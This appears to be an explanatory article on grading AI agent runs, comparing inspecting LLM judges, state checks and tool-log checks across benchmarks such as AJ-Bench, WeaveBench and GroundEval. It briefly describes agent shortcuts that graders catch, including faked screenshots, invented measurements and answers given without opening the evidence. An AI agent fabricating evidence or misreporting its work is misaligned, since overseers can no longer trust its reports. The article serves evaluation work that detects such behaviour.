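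The judge also doesn't need the agent's account of the work. *StateAct* (2026) calls a separate model whenever the agent says it has finished. This model receives only the instruction and access to the machine, so a confident closing message can't affect its verdict. It has to find the file or record that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, it sends the agent back to fix the problem, up to three times.

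### How much inspection helps

*AJ-Bench* has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. The search tasks require finding facts on the web, the data tasks involve folders and Postgres databases, and the office tasks use slides, documents and spreadsheets from OSWorld. The researchers gave the same model either the record of the run alone or the record plus tools for inspecting the result. They measured F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

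With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained about 6 points on search, 4 on data and 24 on office tasks, while DeepSeek gained about 14 on search, 9 on data and 14 on office tasks. These averages count seven groups of tasks equally, although some are small. Weighting the groups by number of runs would give overall gains of about 10 points for GPT-5 mini and 14 for DeepSeek.

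The paper's error rates are more informative than F1. The table pools the error rates for the data and office tasks. The search rows cover the larger of the two search groups and count individual items in an answer instead of whole runs.

| Tasks | Model | False positives, reading only | False positives, with tools | False negatives, reading only | False negatives, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
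| Search | GPT-5 mini | 39% | 37% | 38% | 28% |
| Search | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Data | GPT-5 mini | 44% | 37% | 31% | 27% |
| Data | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 52% | 22% | 8% |
| Office | GPT-5 mini | 28% | 16% | 53% | 27% |
| Office | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 18% | 38% | 20% |

Inspecting the environment helped the judges recognise good work much more than it helped them reject bad work. On search tasks, DeepSeek passed more wrong items with tools than without. The most surprising result is that DeepSeek still passed about half of the failed runs on the data tasks, even though it could query the database. By reading the transcript alone, both models had an F1 of about 63 on those tasks, the same as a judge that passed everything.

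The large gain on office tasks may have arisen partly because the judges that only read the record had little information. The recorded office run that the paper prints is a list of clicks, coordinates and screenshot file names. A judge that received the screenshots would probably have done better. A stronger model can also make up for the lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, more than GPT-5 mini scored with tools.

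### Why access isn't enough

When DeepSeek misjudged data tasks, it was mostly because it misread what the tools returned or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Only about 7% of its errors on folders and 9% on databases came from calling the wrong tool or failing to call one. A judge with access to a database can inspect what the agent left behind, but it still has to work out what should be there.

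In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in a program that detects objects in 3D scans. One layer of the program's neural network was set to accept 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent added an unrelated line and left the layer unchanged. The judge read the whole file but focused mostly on the added line and didn't check the faulty layer.

Another task asked the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The agent moved one file from each of seven pairs and left the other in place. The judge noticed this and considered the stricter reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's version as defensible. The benchmark's script requires both copies to move. Plenty of people would agree with the judge, so some of the measured errors are probably disagreements about what the task requires.

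In a third case, the judge looked for a file called `answer.html`, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent hadn't created it, but the system recorded a pass. *AJ-Bench* suggests that the judge ran out of room for a final verdict or that the software mistook an earlier line for the verdict. If the software finds no clear verdict, it should record none and ask again, as Dücker and colleagues' judge does.

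Allowing the judge more rounds of inspection raised F1, especially when the limit was low, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Tools also did not help every model on every task. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on folders fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it was given tools.

### Grading 24 banking assignments

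Dücker and colleagues studied work that cannot be graded by a simple comparison of fields. Their test set has 24 investment-banking assignments, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and presenting the result in slides. The assignments take a banker five hours on average, and each has 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria, 2,464 in all. Two bankers independently judged every criterion for one agent's run per assignment. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (a kappa of 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

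The researchers built a judge called Gandalf on three principles:

- The judge decides for each criterion which files to open and what to run, because a fixed procedure can't anticipate every check.
- It works in the agent's own environment with the original files. A spreadsheet converted to text may show a total of 480 but not whether a formula produced it.
- It receives written guidance on conventions that the criteria take for granted, such as when an accountant writes a cost as a negative number.

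They compared Gandalf with three existing graders, all using Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested all four graders on 396 criteria for personal errands, in which the agent sends messages and makes calendar entries. The costs cover the model calls needed to grade all 24 runs in each set once.

| Grader | What it reads | Errors, banking | Cost, banking | Errors, errands | Cost, errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
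| Gandalf | Whatever files it opens | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Changed files, converted to text | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | The record of the run | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, by a fixed procedure | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Gandalf made the fewest errors on both sets, but a grader that only read the record came within about two percentage points. The grader that opened files by a fixed procedure did much worse than the one that only read the record. Inspection therefore seems to help only when the judge can choose what to inspect, and even then the gain in accuracy here is modest.

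The difference in cost on the banking tasks is larger, but much of it comes from how many criteria each judge graded at once rather than from inspection. Gandalf graded about 50 criteria in each session, while AutoRubric sent the whole record again for every criterion. When Gandalf graded only four criteria per session, its cost rose to $71.85. A transcript judge would presumably also save money by grading 50 criteria at once.

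In the study, switching the guidance and the extra data tools on or off left F1 between 0.873 and 0.881, a range too narrow to show that either has an effect. The judge could open the files in every version, so this experiment didn't test the benefit of opening them. RewardKit, a similar judge from another team, was about as accurate as Gandalf on the banking tasks with three of four models and cost 24% to 44% less.

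The choice of model changed which way Gandalf tended to err. With Gemini 3 Flash, it passed about 14% of unmet criteria and rejected 7% of met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it passed about 3% and rejected 16%, though F1 was nearly the same. The GPT-6.1 Sol version would probably suit selecting runs for training.

### Checks on records and on the tool log

Programs still grade exact details better than judges do. In *OpenComputer* (2026), state checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 desktop runs, while a judge that read the actions and chose screenshots to examine matched on 95. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells can detect the error. *TimeWarp* (2026), a set of web tasks, accordingly uses programs as its main graders and a judge for only two subjective goals.

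Some requirements concern how the agent does the task rather than the result, and a grader can check many of them using the tool log. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) compares the log with a list of places the agent had to search and evidence it was allowed to use. Suppose someone asks whether Morgan could have known on 5 March that a customer was about to leave. An agent that answers from a report dated 12 March has used evidence Morgan didn't have, even if its answer is right. A program can detect this by comparing the two dates.

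The paper's main example is less convincing. An agent said that no page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on a certain day. Such a page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two language models rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85, whereas *GroundEval* gave it zero. But the models were given only the question and the answer, so they couldn't tell what the agent had opened. And because the answer was wrong, comparing it with the stored correct answer would also have caught the error. The log is most useful when the answer is right but the agent had no proper basis for it.

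Flynt combines the scores for the answer and the route as

score = (*w*ₐ · answer + *w*ₜ · route) · (1 − *v*)²,

where *v* is the rate of forbidden actions among the tool calls. The penalty is severe for an agent that often breaks the rules, but an agent that opens one confidential file in 20 calls keeps 90% of its score. If a single breach matters, it should fail the run outright. The log also has gaps. It can't show evidence that someone pasted into the agent's instructions beforehand, and a person still has to review the list of required and permitted sources.

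### Reading files, logs and actions together

The 114 tasks in *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) require an agent to use both a graphical desktop and the command line, for example to spot a fault on a monitoring dashboard and then repair a configuration file. After each task, a single judge, running in a separate process, opens the files, screenshots and logs, and checks the agent's actions for nine kinds of shortcut, such as faked screenshots and invented measurements.

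The judge scores the required deliverables, *d*, and eight aspects of the work, with average *p*. The final score is zero if the judge finds strong evidence of a shortcut, and otherwise

score = min(*p*, *d*).

A run passes at 0.8. Because the formula takes the lower score, tidy work can't make up for a poor deliverable.

GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when a judge saw only the deliverables, but only 33.3% under the full procedure, a drop from 61 passes to 38. Across four GPT models, the pass rate fell by 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points.

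*WeaveBench* treats these drops as lower bounds on the inflation from outcome-only grading, because the agents were told not to fabricate evidence. This assumes the full judge is right whenever it disagrees with the outcome-only grader. Under the full procedure, even a perfect deliverable fails if two of the eight aspects score zero, and one of those aspects is efficiency, so some of the 23 runs may have failed for clumsy work rather than cheating. The outcome-only grader was also a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well state checks written for these tasks would have done. Dong and colleagues argue more generally that every judge added to a benchmark is another instrument to validate against human labels.

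### One task divided among three graders

Suppose a hotel guest wants to arrive on 5 May instead of 3 May and keep the old price. The hotel has a room, but it costs €40 more, and the agent isn't allowed to waive the difference. The agent should look up the new rate, get the guest's agreement, change the booking and tell them plainly that the old price no longer applies.

| Requirement | Grader | Evidence |
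|---|---|---|
| The booking has the new dates and the new price | State check | The final booking record |
| All other records are unchanged | State check | The hotel's records before and after |
| The agent looked up the rate before changing the booking | Check on the tool log | The order of two calls |
| The guest agreed to the price first, and the agent was honest about it | Judge | The conversation and the final booking |
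| The reply is clear and polite | Judge, as a separate score | The reply |

The judge can extract the €40 from the reply and a program can compare it with the booking, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the amount is correct. *VReAct* (2026) follows the same principle by giving a judge only a question that no program can answer.

Consider three runs. In run A, the agent does everything right but writes a stiff reply. In run B, it explains the price well but never saves the new dates. In run C, it changes the booking correctly but tells the guest that the old price still applies.

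| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other records unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate looked up first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price agreed and honestly explained | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear and polite | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all five | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product of the first four | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the scores with a pass mark of 0.8 passes all three runs. Scale AI's test with corrupted documents showed the same weakness. Multiplying the four required conditions, as ThinkingBox does, passes only run A. The style score stays outside the product, so it can help compare two successful agents but can't make a failed one pass. For partial scores, a minimum is usually safer than a product, because five scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.59.

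*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) also puts programs ahead of the judge in its benchmark, Tool-Veritas. The programs first check the required changes. A judge assesses matters such as policy and the quality of the confirmation only if every check passes, so it can't overrule a failure. The combined verdicts agreed with experts 95.5% of the time. This order also saves model calls, although someone diagnosing failures may want the judge's comments on every run.

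Strict rules for combining verdicts, such as requiring every criterion to pass, make false negatives more common. If a judge wrongly rejected 7% of met criteria, as Gandalf did, and its errors were independent, it would fail about 19% of correct runs on a task with three judged criteria.

### What the extra checking costs

Combined graders need most of the engineering that state checks need, plus a safe way for the judge to access the environment. *AJ-Bench* replayed each office run on its own cloud machine and dropped tasks whose final state changed between replays. It also left out shopping and travel searches because prices change too quickly. Judges that inspect the environment therefore remain largely untested on the live websites where state checks are hardest to write.

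A grader's model calls can cost as much as the runs it grades. Generating the 24 banking runs cost $14.36, and grading them once cost $9.81 with Gandalf and $80.92 with AutoRubric. Human labeling is slower. Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 hours of expert time reviewing 496 runs, or nearly 11 minutes per run.

A judge's verdicts also vary between repeats. The same team evaluated one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which a language model grades, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. They attribute the spread to the grading, but they describe the repeats as benchmark runs, so some of it may come from the agent behaving differently. Judges with tools vary too. Over three repeats on the 24 Word runs in *AJ-Bench*, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's F1 ran from 64 to 93.

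An inspecting judge can miss a fault because it never opened the right file. A program can catch some of these cases by checking the judge's tool log. In the hotel task, it could reject any verdict on the guest's price if the log shows that the judge never opened the final booking.
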